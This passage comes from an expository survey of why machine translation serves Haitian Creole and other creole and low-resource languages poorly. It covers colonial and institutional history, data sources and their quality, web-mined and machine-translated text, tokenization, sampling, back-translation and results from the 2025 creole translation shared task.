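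The team ranked the languages by their number of models and found a break at about rank 116, after which the number falls faster. Each doubling of the rank number reduces the number of models by 46 percent before the break and by 69 percent after it. Nearly all the languages before the break are official languages of a state or international body, with schools, publishers and government offices that use them. This suggests that official support matters, but states also tend to choose large languages, so the break alone cannot show how much.

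Among the 1,732 languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained about 30 percent of the variation in the number of models. A language with ten times as many speakers had, on average, about twice as many models. Languages with far fewer models than their number of speakers predicts were mostly in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based contact language with some 85 million speakers, had 10 models. Igbo, with about 31 million speakers in Nigeria and nearby countries, had the same number as Breton, which has about 200,000 speakers in France. Languages with more models than expected were overwhelmingly European, and included Finnish, several Saami languages and Latin. Occhini and colleagues attribute this to European Union support for minority languages.

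This map fits both the colonial explanation and the others, since the neglected regions are also poorer and their languages often have less state support. The United States and Australia help more in separating the causes. Both are rich, yet only 14 percent of languages in the United States and 6.8 percent in Australia had a model, compared with 14.7 percent in Nigeria. A country's wealth evidently does not always benefit the languages its settlers displaced. However, many of these languages now have very few speakers, which would limit investment in them anyway.

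The study also introduced an index called EQUATE, which estimates how ready a language is for new technology. It combines 29 features in three groups: existing data and tools, digital infrastructure such as internet access, and social and economic conditions. The weights within each group come from surveys of experts. The index is the cube root of the product of the three group scores, so a high score in one group cannot fully make up for a low score in another. A language that scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would get about 0.43, compared with a simple average of 0.63. The team found 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, that seemed ready but had fewer than three models or other language tools. A lack of basic resources does not fully explain why these languages have so few.

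In one of the study's statistical models, the strongest predictor of how many models a language had was whether it had a Bible translation. This fits the importance of scripture as training text, but a Bible translation may also indicate other advantages, such as a standard spelling or a long history of schooling. The study warns that the growing gap could reinforce colonial power structures, but this is an untested interpretation because none of its indicators measures colonial history.

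### A direct test of empire

Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, included a measure of imperial history. Fukui rated the digital support for 300 writing systems, from web text to keyboards, and for 45 of them also examined why models need more tokens for some than for others. Writing systems with greater imperial intervention tended to have fewer speakers, those with fewer speakers tended to have less web text, and those with less web text tended to need more tokens per character. Multiplying the strengths of these links (−0.68 × 1.08 × −0.40) gives an indirect effect of about 0.29. Fukui found no clear direct effect of imperial intervention after accounting for the number of speakers and the amount of web text.

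This is what one would expect if empires affected today's software only through the communities and texts they left behind, but the evidence is weak. The more cautious of two estimates put the indirect effect between −0.04 and 0.67, a range that includes zero, and leaving out Coptic alone reduced the estimated effect to about 0.20. The test is also too broad for the main question here, because English, Vietnamese, Maltese and Haitian Creole all use Latin letters, so differences between writing systems cannot explain the differences between these languages.

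### Small languages with strong institutions

Icelandic suggests that a language can be well served without having many speakers or a history free of foreign rule. It has fewer than 400,000 speakers, and Iceland was under Danish rule for centuries. But Icelanders kept writing in their own language and had a complete printed Bible by 1584. Iceland is also wealthy, and from 2019 its government paid for a national program to build language technology.

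Basque had a harder start, because Francisco Franco's dictatorship, which ended in 1975, kept it out of schools and public life for years. Basque scholars agreed on the basis of a common written standard in 1968, and the language became co-official in part of northern Spain in 1979. Haitian Creole reached the same stages not much later, with an official spelling around 1980 and official status in 1987. The Basque government then paid for schools, publishing and broadcasting in Basque, while Haiti's governments continued to work mostly in French. The Basque Country is also one of Spain's richest regions, so Basque had both policy and money behind it, and its success does not show whether either would have been enough alone.

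Maltese is perhaps the closest comparison with Haitian Creole. Malta was a British colony until 1964, and Italian was long the language of its courts and educated elite. Maltese became an official language in 1934. It became an official language of the European Union when Malta joined in 2004, and translators began producing EU laws in Maltese. Their work created the kind of official parallel text that Haiti's constitution required but its governments did not supply. In the tests by Hakimov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 in Maltese and 91.8 in English. Some downloadable models did very badly in Maltese, and one scored 2.3, so official support has not guaranteed good results in every model.

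### Colonized languages with large states behind them

Vietnam and Haiti were both French colonies, but Joshi and colleagues place Vietnamese in their second-highest class for available data. Before French rule, Vietnamese already had a written tradition and a spelling in Latin letters that missionaries had developed. After declaring independence in 1945, Vietnam's new government made Vietnamese the language of education, eventually including universities. Vietnamese also has many more speakers than Haitian Creole, and Vietnam is now richer than Haiti. Because of these other differences, the comparison can't isolate the effect of schooling, but it does show that French colonial rule alone isn't enough to explain a lack of data.

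Indonesian is a form of Malay, which was already a trade language across the islands and which the Dutch used for much of their administration. Indonesian nationalists adopted it as the language of unity in 1928, and it became the official language at independence. Most of the country's other languages have not had the same support. Gorontalo, for example, has about a million native speakers on Sulawesi, but Ranathunga and de Silva found it missing from Google Translate, Facebook and the main multilingual models of the time. The Dutch ruled speakers of both languages, so much of the difference between them comes from the choice of a national language.

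South Africa gives another example of differences among colonized languages. *Charting the Landscape of African NLP* (2025) lists Afrikaans, Tswana, Pedi and Tsonga among the 20 African languages that researchers study most, even though Tsonga has only about 2.5 million speakers. All four are official languages of South Africa, which has one of the continent's largest economies and many of its universities.

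### Amharic and the limits of the colonial explanation

Colonial suppression is probably not the only cause of the gap, because Amharic is also poorly served. Ethiopia was never a long-term European colony, although Italy occupied it from 1936 to 1941. Amharic has its own script, centuries of written texts and a long history as the language of government, yet Joshi and colleagues placed it in class 2. They also cite a test in which software that had to match English sentences with their translations failed 60.7 percent of the time for Amharic and 7.8 percent for Arabic, a related language with much more text.

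Ethiopia's poverty is a likely reason, since fewer people with internet access means less text online. Political power within the country also mattered. For much of the twentieth century, Ethiopian governments promoted Amharic in schools and allowed little use of Oromo, which has more native speakers. Blasi and colleagues describe Oromo as a large and severely underserved language. A state can therefore exclude a language much as a colonial government did, even without European rule.

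### What correlations cannot separate

If colonial rule made a country poorer, and poverty then reduced the amount of text in its languages, colonial rule had part of its effect through wealth. Comparing equally wealthy countries would remove that part, and might show no difference between colonized and uncolonized countries even if colonial rule had caused most of the original gap. The strong results for GDP are therefore not evidence against the colonial explanation, though they would also fit if colonial history had made little difference.

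Language policy can also affect wealth. In *Language Policy and Human Development*, David Laitin and Rajesh Ramachandran found lower levels of education and health in countries where the official language was very different from local ones. To argue that language choice was a cause, they used each country's distance from the places where writing began. Countries farther away were less likely to have an old written language to adopt, and so more likely to keep a colonial one. The argument works only if that distance did not affect development in other ways, such as through trade or the early growth of states, which is difficult to prove.

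In *The historical sources of language policy*, Laitin and Ramachandran (2025) identify two factors that predict official use of local languages: a written tradition from before colonial or missionary contact, and little linguistic diversity within the borders that colonial powers drew. Vietnam had both. In Haiti, nearly everyone spoke Creole, but Creole had no earlier written tradition. A University at Buffalo page on the research describes a similar result in Rwanda, Burundi and Eswatini, where early primary classes tend to use the shared local language but the colonial language persists in high-status settings.

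It is hard to test the effect of colonial history by comparing speakers of the same language across a colonial border. Hausa, for example, has millions of speakers in both Nigeria, which Britain ruled, and Niger, which France ruled. Translation systems are trained on Hausa text without separating the two countries, and counts of the available data also combine them. Researchers would first have to find out which country each text came from, which web collections rarely record.

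## What the available translation data contains

Developers can rarely pay for enough translation to train a system for a low-resource language, so they mostly collect text that people produced for other reasons, such as Bibles, church magazines, government reports, dictionaries and bilingual websites. The system works best on subjects and styles common in this text, and it can reproduce the text's mistakes.

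### How researchers gathered text in 41 Creole languages

In 2024 Shurtz and colleagues published Kreyòl-MT, then the largest translation dataset for Creole languages. It has 14.5 million Creole sentences with translations, in 41 languages, 21 of which had no such dataset before. For 25 languages, the team did a new search of research papers and public databases, and looked on the web for books with translations. They also wrote to researchers in places where people speak these languages, but few replied. They found 107 sources, including cultural anthologies, teaching materials and government documents. They extracted text from 39 and left out the other 68 because their formats would have taken too much work.

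Some websites already paired each sentence with its translation. Others had a whole article in each language, so the team split the articles at punctuation marks, matched the pieces and corrected errors by hand. No one on the team was proficient in Seychellois Creole, so a Louisiana Creole speaker and a Haitian Creole speaker checked that text. They could follow it because all three languages get most of their words from French.

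This work added about 262,000 new pairs, less than 2 percent of the total. The rest came from earlier collections, and the team left out 10.6 million of those pairs when training its own models.

The team left Haitian Creole out of the 25 languages because it already knew of sources with plenty of Haitian text. Those sources did contain many sentences, but most were in the web-mined set that the team later rejected. As a result, the team did not search for books, school materials and official documents in Haitian Creole, as it did for much smaller languages. Haitian Creole still gained about 123,000 new pairs, more than any other language, probably because the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints supplied unpublished text in Haitian Creole, Papiamento and Tok Pisin. These three languages account for more than four-fifths of the new pairs, most of them religious. By contrast, 17 of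 the 41 languages have between 147 and 480 pairs each, apparently example sentences from an online atlas of creole grammar.

### How the subject of the text affects translation

Shurtz and colleagues also sorted their sentences by subject. The Haitian Creole counts include a few thousand sentences without translations.

| Subject | Haitian Creole sentences |
|---|---|
| Bible | 71,958 |
| Other religious text | 115,583 |
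| Education | 9,359 |
| Wikipedia | 5,452 |
| Stories | 4 |
| News | 0 |
| Law | 0 |
| Mixed or other | 5,828,317 |

Outside the mixed group, 93 percent of the sentences are religious, largely because churches translated into Creole when the state did not. The mixed group comes mostly from the web and may contain some news or legal text, but nobody has labeled it.

Seychellois Creole has only about 88,000 native speakers, but it accounts for all of the collection's 443,948 legal sentences. Haitian Creole has none, even though Creole is an official language in both Haiti and Seychelles. This partly reflects the decision not to search for more Haitian text, but a search would probably not have found anything comparable, since Haiti's government has published so little in Creole. Nearly all of the Seychellois legal text is untranslated, so a system can learn from it how official Seychellois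 reads but not which English or French phrases it corresponds to.

A mismatch between training text and everyday use can greatly reduce translation quality. In 2023 Nathaniel Robinson and colleagues built a Haitian Creole system trained mainly on religious text. Its BLEU score fell from 68.0 on similar text to 14.7 on Wikipedia-style text. Religious writing repeats many phrases, so a test sentence from the same kind of source often contains wording the system has already seen. An encyclopedia has more unfamiliar names, dates and technical terms. Everyday use also requires sentences unlike those in the Bible, which discusses healing but doesn't specify how many milliliters of medicine to give a child. Some of the 53-point difference probably comes from the tests, since the Wikipedia-style sentences may be harder for any system.

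More varied text seems to help even with religious translation. Shurtz and colleagues tested their best model on religious passages from an earlier project, whose model was trained only on religious text. The newer model did better in 26 of 34 translation directions, but it also had much more training text, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from variety.

Government and aid documents cover practical subjects that scripture leaves out, but they bring other problems. One widely used set of Haitian Creole and English text comes from a 2011 translation competition and includes messages sent after the 2010 earthquake. It is a rare source of informal Creole about urgent needs, but Shurtz and colleagues excluded it because it may contain information that identifies people.

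For Louisiana Creole and French Guianese Creole, the same team relied heavily on works more than a century old and kept their original spelling. A system trained on these texts may produce spellings that readers no longer use.

Dictionaries add words that never occur in the available sentences, but they do little to help a system choose between meanings. In Haitian Creole, a legal right is *dwa*, but the right arm is *bra dwat*. A word list that pairs "right" only with *dwa* would give a system the wrong word for a note about an injured right arm.

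### Sentences written for training

Some organizations pay for small sets of new translations to fill these gaps. Google's SMOL, for example, contains professional translations into more than 100 languages. One part has sentences selected to cover as many different words as possible, and the other has short documents on varied topics. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) describes SMOL as more conversational and less tidy than FLORES+, a standard set of professionally translated test sentences.

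Even a good translation from English tends to follow English topics and phrasing. *MameLoshnLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in its translation test for Yiddish, a Germanic language with about a million speakers. The test matches articles and literature that native speakers wrote in Yiddish with published English versions. Its 5,287 pairs make it the largest test of its kind, but this method requires texts already published in both languages, which many low-resource languages lack.

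Meta's MeDLEy is a training set for 108 languages with extremely little text. Its creators wrote the original passages in several languages, then had people translate them into the rest. Alastruey and colleagues commissioned it because existing collections, even with SMOL included, still contain too much formal and religious writing and too little everyday speech or dialect. But commissioned sets are tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of Bible sentences the same team used.

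### Translations that software finds on the web

Most of the largest collections come from software that searches the web for translations. For CCAligned, the software pairs web pages whose addresses differ only in a language code, such as "en" for English and "ht" for Haitian Creole, on the assumption that the two pages have the same content. A program called LASER then turns each sentence into a vector and pairs sentences whose vectors are close together. WikiMatrix uses LASER to match sentences across language editions of Wikipedia. Developers can build such collections without anyone reading the pairs.

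For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had 51 volunteers check samples from five large web collections. The volunteers examined 205 sets, each containing one language's text from one collection, and read up to about 100 lines from most of them. They counted an imperfect translation as usable if it conveyed the overall meaning. Even so, less than half of the text was usable in 87 of the sets, and the samples from 15 sets had no usable text.

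| Collection | Type of text | Usable, counting each language equally | Usable, counting each sentence equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | Parallel | 29% | 54% |
| WikiMatrix | Parallel | 24% | 51% |
| ParaCrawl | Parallel | 76% | 83% |
| mC4 | Monolingual | 72% | 93% |
| OSCAR | Monolingual | 87% | 99% |

The averages over sentences are higher because the largest languages have most of the sentences and usually the cleanest text. English makes up 36 percent of mC4, so a developer who checked random lines from the whole collection would see few of the problems in small languages. The volunteers deliberately examined many of the smallest sets, so the averages over languages may be lower than for a random sample of languages.

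Many errors came from language-identification software, which can choose only from the languages on its list and so may assign text in any other language to one that looks similar. Much of the text labeled Shona, a language of Zimbabwe and Mozambique, in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, from Rwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, from Ghana. Kreutzer and colleagues also found that 48 sets labeled as sign languages in JW300, a collection from the Jehovah's Witnesses website, contained written text in larger languages, mostly English or Spanish.

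In other cases, the software matched sentences that looked alike but had different meanings. For example, it paired an English sentence saying that Boris Johnson was prime minister of the United Kingdom with a Dutch sentence saying that Mark Rutte was prime minister of the Netherlands. A translation system trained on many such pairs may replace names, dates or numbers with others that sound plausible. A reader who knows only one of the languages would be unlikely to notice.

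CCAligned had 558,167 Haitian Creole pairs. In the sample, 56 percent of the pairs were correct, but only 8 percent were correct and contained a natural sentence or a long fragment of one. Most of the other correct pairs were boilerplate, such as repeated page headings. Another 35 percent of the sample were wrong translations. OSCAR had only 10 lines labeled as Haitian Creole, and 3 of them were usable.

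Kreutzer and colleagues found some evidence that these errors affect translation. For 21 languages, they compared the audit with the BLEU scores of a system trained on CCAligned, WikiMatrix and similar text. The scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the number of training sentences and 0.73 with the estimated number of correct sentences, but the difference is small for a sample of only 21 languages.

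Filtering out bad text can remove good text too. When the team cleaned CCAligned's Oromo set with a stronger language identifier, the share of text actually in Oromo rose from 2 percent to 33 percent, but the set shrank from 22,000 sentences to about 1,000 and lost half of its correct sentences. Shurtz and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in their Creole data, where cleaning usually helped the languages with more text but sometimes hurt those with only a few hundred sentence pairs.

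### How much web text comes from machine translation

Kreutzer and colleagues did not estimate how much of the text was machine translation, so a machine-translated sentence could count as correct. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* by looking for sentences that existed in many languages. They started with sentence pairs that software had mined from web pages collected between 2017 and 2020. If English "hello" matched both Spanish "hola" and Portuguese "olá", they joined all three into one group. The full collection had 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

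Sets of translations that cover many languages are more likely to contain machine output, because machine translation makes each extra language easy to add. The quality scores are consistent with this. On a version of COMET that doesn't need a reference translation, average quality fell from 74.5 for sentences in two languages to 68.3 for those in eight or more. Sentences in the ten languages with the most data appeared in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for sentences in the ten languages with the least data.

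Groups of three or more languages contained 57.1 percent of the translated sentences in the collection, not of the whole web. Thompson and colleagues also concluded that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text in lower-resource languages, but this is less certain. They measured quality only in translations among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. They could not calculate what share of sentences had a translation in the 36 languages with the least data, because they did not know how many sentences existed in total.

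The team doesn't expect the same pattern in languages that translation software doesn't support. Adding a language to a popular service may therefore worsen its future training data, because website owners can then produce large amounts of bad text in it. Haitian Creole has this risk because Google Translate supports it. Most other Creole languages were, until recently, too poorly supported to attract much automatic translation.

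The choice of articles was also poor. Conversation and opinion, as the researchers classed them, made up 22.5 percent of the sentences found in two languages but 40.1 percent of those found in eight or more. Most of the sentences they looked up from this category came from low-quality English articles on subjects such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. The publishers had probably translated these articles into many languages for advertising revenue. Even perfect translations of them would do little to help a system learn to translate hospital instructions.

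Software that matches sentences with their translations can favor machine translations over human ones. Thompson and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the same sentences and found that one such program, LASER, usually rated the machine versions as closer to the original, by about 3 percentage points on average. A developer who keeps only the closest matches may therefore discard good human translations and keep more literal machine ones.

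A more recent count, by Katz and colleagues in 2026, covers Yiddish in mC4. They looked for websites where Yiddish was one of many automatically generated versions, ran a second language identifier, and checked hundreds of sites and sample pages by hand. Only 42.2 percent of the pages came from known sources of genuine Yiddish. At least 29.8 percent appeared to be machine translation, and 21.9 percent were Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet. mC4 dates from 2021, so the dataset does not include translated text added to the web since then.

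### How bad translations return through Wikipedia

Wikipedia gives machine translations another route into training data. Contributors who don't speak a language well can use translation software to add articles in it. Developers then collect the articles as training text, and often repeat Wikipedia several times in the training mix because they consider it reliable. The next system learns the earlier one's mistakes as normal usage, and contributors may use that system to create more articles. The risk is greatest in small languages, where there is little other text online and few editors to correct mistakes.

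An MIT Technology Review article from September 2025, *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, reports that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Kenneth Wehr, who took over the edition about four years before the article appeared, began by deleting almost everything. According to a later proposal to close the edition, only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades, translation tools had often produced nonsense, and keeping the site open could harm the language.

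Greenlandic is an official language, but people in Greenland still have to use Danish for many purposes. Eurac Research's *Greenland* notes that public authorities often write legal documents in Danish, and that students who go to university in Denmark study mainly in Danish or English. Eurac Research treats the Wikipedia case as part of this wider exclusion.

The same magazine article suggests the problem is widespread. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60 percent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also checked the edition in Inuktitut, a related language spoken in Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the longer pages contained some machine-translated text. These are rough estimates, and the volunteers' figures may reflect the articles they happened to notice.

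*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) gives a more systematic count. It flagged articles that contributors had created with Wikipedia's own translation tool or that bots had created or frequently edited. In Swahili, 44 of 106 articles (41.5 percent) met one of these conditions, compared with 15 percent in Hindi and no more than 7 percent in most European editions. But the count covered only articles on subjects chosen for a comparison of science and religion. It also included translations that people may have corrected, and it could miss text copied from another translation service.

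Other research has tested whether such text makes language models worse. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024), which studies Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia, describes earlier experiments in which models trained on bot-written or template-translated articles did worse than models trained on human writing. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) applied filters made for messy web pages to every non-English edition of Wikipedia. The filters removed much of the text, including repeated templates, bot-written articles and passages in the wrong language. Models trained on the remaining text generally matched or outperformed models trained on the unfiltered text, with the largest gains in the lowest-quality editions.

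These experiments tested language models in general, not only translation systems. They support the claim that bad Wikipedia text can harm a model, but none tracked mistakes from one translation system through Wikipedia into the next. How much the cycle worsens translation over time is still unknown.

One way to avoid the problem is to use text written before machine translation became common. Katz and colleagues built a new Yiddish collection of 915 million words, about 723 million of them from more than 12,000 scanned books. After further training on this collection and some English, Meta's Llama 3.1 produced more natural Yiddish than general models of similar size, with fewer German-like forms. The improvement may be due partly to the amount of Yiddish added, not just its quality. Few low-resource languages have so many books to scan.

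## How a model learns to translate a language with little text

After gathering the available text, developers decide how often to train the model on each language, how to split its words into tokens, and which other languages to include in the model. They can also add examples translated by an earlier system. These choices can make a large difference for a language with little text, even when the amount of genuine text stays the same.

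### How often each language appears in training

During training, software repeatedly draws batches of sentences from the whole collection. If it draws them at random, a language with 1 percent of the text supplies about 1 percent of the examples. Many developers raise that share with temperature sampling, which makes a language's share proportional to its amount of data raised to the power 1/T:

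*p*ₗ = *n*ₗ^(1/T) ÷ (sum of *n*^(1/T) over all languages)

Here *p*ₗ is the share of examples that come from language *l*, *n*ₗ is the number of sentences in that language, and T is the temperature. The formula matches the one Blasi and colleagues used to weight languages by their speakers, with 1/T in place of τ. At T = 1 each language keeps its natural share, and higher temperatures bring the shares closer together.

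Suppose a collection has 100 million French sentences and 1 million Haitian Creole sentences. At T = 5, French gets a weight of 100,000,000^(1/5), or about 39.8, and Creole gets 1,000,000^(1/5), or about 15.8. Creole's share is 15.8 ÷ (39.8 + 15.8), or about 28 percent. The last two columns of the table assume that the software draws 101 million sentences, the size of the whole collection.

| T | French share | Creole share | Average uses of each French sentence | Average uses of each Creole sentence |
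|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.9 | 9 |
| 5 | 71.5% | 28.5% | 0.7 | 29 |

Repeating the Creole sentences gives them more influence on the network, but it adds no new words or constructions. After enough repeats, the model starts to memorize the sentences and stops improving on new ones. The model also learns from less French, because more than a quarter of the French sentences go unused in the same amount of training.

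In *EdinHelsOW WMT 2025 CreoleMT System Description*, Rowe, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) trained a model on seven creoles related to Portuguese, using a sampling temperature of T = 2. Papiamento, from Aruba, Curaçao and Bonaire, had 105,805 training pairs with English, while Angolar, from São Tomé and Príncipe, had 71. By these counts, T = 2 raises Angolar's share of the training examples from 0.04 percent to about 1.2 percent. The model usually did better than the team's other models in Angolar and two other languages with very little text, and the team thought sampling was the likely reason. But the other models had different starting points, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

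Repeating a small language's sentences a fixed number of times has a similar effect. In *Krey-All WMT 2025 CreoleMT System Description*, Ayasi (2025) had 2,070 training pairs for Seychellois Creole and 19,100 for its close relative, Mauritian Creole. Using the Seychellois pairs ten times worked no better than using them five times.

### Why some languages need more tokens

Developers usually build a model's list of tokens with a method called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters or bytes, the units in which computers store text. It then repeatedly merges the neighboring pair that occurs most often into a new token, until the list reaches a fixed size. In mostly English text, "t" and "h" merge early and soon join "e" to form "the". The Haitian word *dlo* becomes a single token only if its letters occur together often enough to merge before the list is full. Otherwise, the model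 reads and writes the word in pieces.

The writing system can widen the gap. An English letter takes one byte and an Amharic letter takes three, so a program that starts from bytes must make many more merges to build a whole Amharic word.

In 2023, Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. The same year, Orevaoghene Ahia and colleagues studied a commercial OpenAI service in 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more for the same content, because the company charged by the token, and got poorer results. Extra tokens also slow the model down, since it writes them one at a time, and can lower quality, because the network uses some of its capacity to put words back together.

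Alastruey and colleagues measured how much a better token list helps. Meta's Llama 3 needed an average of 80.7 tokens per sentence across the 212 languages of FLORES+. They doubled the list from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens by continuing the merging process on a more even mix of languages. They also changed the rule that first splits text into words, which had worked badly for rare scripts and languages with many accent marks. The average fell to 44.8 tokens, so at a fixed price per token the same text would cost about 44 percent less.

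The team then trained two copies of a small Llama model on the same data for the same number of steps, one with each token list. It scored them with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words and word pairs. With the longer list, the average score rose from 17.8 to 22.5 when translating out of English and from 35.9 to 38.7 when translating into it. Even the languages with the most data gained about 2 points when translating out of English. These averages don't show how much Haitian Creole gained. Its penalty is probably smaller than Amharic's, because it uses Latin letters and shares many letter sequences with French.

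### What a related language can contribute

Transfer can draw on shared grammar as well as shared words. For example, the Haitian past marker *te* has a counterpart in Martinican Creole, *té*, so training on sentences in one language can help the model translate the other.

Kreyòl-MT tested two ways of using transfer. It trained some models from scratch on the creole data alone and built others from mBART-50, a model already trained to repair damaged sentences and then to translate among 50 languages, none of them creoles. Starting from mBART-50 raised chrF by an average of 8.1 points for translation out of creoles but only 1.4 points for translation into them, probably because mBART-50 could already produce English and French but had to learn to produce creoles from the same small collection. The mBART-50 models, which were larger, also took up to a week to train, compared with at most two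 days for those trained from scratch.

Some of the smallest languages did surprisingly well. Vincentian Creole, with only 321 sentence pairs, scored up to 66.9 chrF into English, and Miskito Coast Creole, with 391, scored up to 60.4. A system trained on so few pairs from a single language would probably have failed. But both languages get most of their words from English, and their test sentences came from the same small collections as their training sentences, so the model would probably do worse on everyday text. The team suspected that the model scored 97.2 from Gullah, a creole of the southeastern United States, into French because it had memorized text. Being related to a larger language doesn't guarantee good results. Papiamento shares many words with Spanish, but translation between the two scored as low as 4.1 when the model had no training pairs for them.

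It is also hard to tell whether a gain comes from the related language. Rowe and colleagues describe an experiment by Marcell Fekete and colleagues, who added small trainable parts called adapters to a translation model for three creoles. The adapters helped whether they had been trained on related languages, unrelated languages or random noise. The researchers concluded that the adapters helped by keeping the model from fitting its few examples too closely, not by carrying over knowledge of another language.

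### Making extra training pairs

Back-translation trains a model to write a low-resource language using text that has no translation. Suppose a developer has a news article in Creole. An existing system translates it into English, often clumsily, and the developer trains the new model to turn that English back into the original Creole. The model learns to write genuine Creole because most of the errors are in the English input.

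Alastruey and colleagues used this method on web text in more than 2,000 languages. They split pages into sentences, removed sentences that a language identifier could not label confidently, and translated the rest. They set a separate threshold for each language, since the identifier tends to give lower confidence scores to small languages even when its label is correct. They then turned each sentence and its translation into vectors and removed pairs whose vectors were too far apart.

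In a test on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), this extra text raised the average chrF++ for the languages with the least data from 20.0 to 24.3 when translating from English and from 38.2 to 41.3 when translating into English. A separate test varied the share of back-translated text in the training mix. For the same languages, the score into English was highest, at 41.1, with 20 percent back-translations and fell to 39.9 at 75 percent. For the languages with the most data, scores kept rising up to 75 percent. The older system probably made more mistakes in the smaller languages, so a large share of its output did more harm there.

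Rowe and colleagues used Kreyòl-MT models to back-translate blogs, a textbook and other new material. They then found that the main Kreyòl-MT model did much worse on subjects outside its own training data, which they acknowledged may have lowered the quality of the back-translated pairs.

### Four teams at the 2025 creole translation task

*Findings of the First Shared Task for Creole Language Machine Translation* (Robinson, Bizon Monroc and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which teams tried many of these methods. It was held at WMT25, the 2025 edition of the field's main annual conference. Two of the four teams that submitted systems could use only the public Kreyòl-MT data and the model that the Kreyòl-MT researchers had trained on it. The other two could use any data or model. No two teams chose the same languages, so the organizers compared each system with an existing model,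 called the baseline.

Ayasi, working under the stricter rules, combined Seychellois Creole with data from Mauritian, Réunion, Louisiana and French Guianese Creole. The best results came from labeling all five as Seychellois, so that the model treated them as dialects of one language. In Ayasi's own test, this raised the BLEU score for translation into English from 34.6 to 35.4, slightly more than keeping separate labels did. The other four creoles gained between 0.9 and 1.3 points from shared training. Tok Pisin, a creole of Papua New Guinea with mostly English words, lost 1.3 points when Ayasi added it to the group. These results fit the idea that only close relatives help, but the differences are small. On the organizers' version of the test, Ayasi's three systems finished in a different order, and Robinson and colleagues judged none of the differences significant.

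Ludovic Mompelat built systems to translate between Martinican Creole and French using LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. The system that translated into French also ranked its training sentences by difficulty and used the ranking to choose which to train on. It scored slightly below the baseline, and the system that translated into Creole roughly matched the baseline. Robinson and colleagues concluded that more training on text a model has already seen helps little, however carefully a developer arranges the text.

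New text had a clearer effect. A fifth team, from Johns Hopkins University, submitted only data, including 5,500 lines from a Belizean textbook with English translations. Training the baseline on the team's new sets raised its chrF++ by 3.2 to 33.3 points. But the test sentences came from the same books and websites as the new training text, so gains on other subjects may be smaller.

Rowe and colleagues tried the most varied set of methods. They collected more text in four of their seven creoles, added 112,000 pairs of English and Portuguese sentences, and tested three families of existing models. In some versions, they also gave each creole's language tag the numbers the model had learned for Portuguese. None of these changes helped in every case. Adding Portuguese sentences to one model raised its chrF from Angolar into English from 21.0 to 25.1, but lowered it from English into Angolar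 from 24.6 to 18.4. Angolar had only 39 test sentences, so chance could explain part of both changes.

Model merging, which averages the parameters of several trained versions of a model, worked better. It raised the best Angolar-to-English score from 27.9 to 35.1. The team also used large language models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, to correct the translations. This usually made the translations worse, though it led to small improvements in 5 of 14 directions. Corrections were always better when the prompt included a bilingual word list, even the short one the team compiled by hand for Angolar.

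The organizers' first results for Rowe and colleagues were misleading because the team's baseline had been trained on some of the test sentences. The baseline scored 93.7 chrF++ from Kabuverdianu, the creole of Cape Verde, into English. On sentences that were in neither system's training data, the baseline scored 56.5 and the team's system scored 61.0. Across the ten directions the organizers retested, the team's best entry led in six, tied in one and trailed in three. One of the new tests had only 23 sentences.

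The table gives chrF++ for each team's best entry, with corrected scores for Kabuverdianu and Papiamento.

| Team | Direction | Baseline | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayasi | Seychellois to English | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Mompelat | Martinican to French | 50.4 | 49.1 |
| Mompelat | French to Martinican | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Rowe and colleagues | Angolar to English | 10.5 | 34.9 |
| Rowe and colleagues | English to Angolar | 8.7 | 33.2 |
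| Rowe and colleagues | Kabuverdianu to English | 56.5 | 61.0 |
| Rowe and colleagues | Papiamento to English | 67.8 | 66.6 |
| Rajcoomar | Mauritian to English | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Rajcoomar | English to Mauritian | 49.7 | 43.1 |

The last two rows come from *KozKreolMRU WMT 2025 CreoleMT System Description* (Rajcoomar, 2025), by an independent researcher. Rajcoomar started with Llama 3.1, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it in three stages. The first used about 18,000 Mauritian sentences without translations, plus a little English and French. More Mauritian text gave worse results, perhaps because the model began to lose what it had learned before. The second stage used about 46,000 translated entries, many of them single words from dictionaries or verses from the Bible. The third used about 2,000 sentences that two native speakers had translated and checked.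 Rajcoomar measured BLEU after each stage on 102 sentences about world politics.

| System | English to Mauritian | Mauritian to English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before training | 4.2 | 28.4 |
| After Mauritian text | 22.5 | 43.3 |
| After translated entries | 26.8 | 41.8 |
| After checked translations | 28.8 | 43.1 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 16.6 | 46.6 |

The largest gains came from text without translations. The dictionary and Bible entries helped the model write Mauritian but slightly lowered its score for translating into English.

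The system scored well below the baseline on the organizers' main test from English into Mauritian, but the baseline had an advantage because it had trained on text from the same sources as the test. On FLORES sentences, which resemble Wikipedia and news text, a version of the system that had not trained on them scored 57.7 chrF, against 49.1 for the baseline. In Papiamento, Rowe and colleagues' system also had its clearest lead over the baseline on material like the text they had collected.

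### Why models read a small language better than they write it

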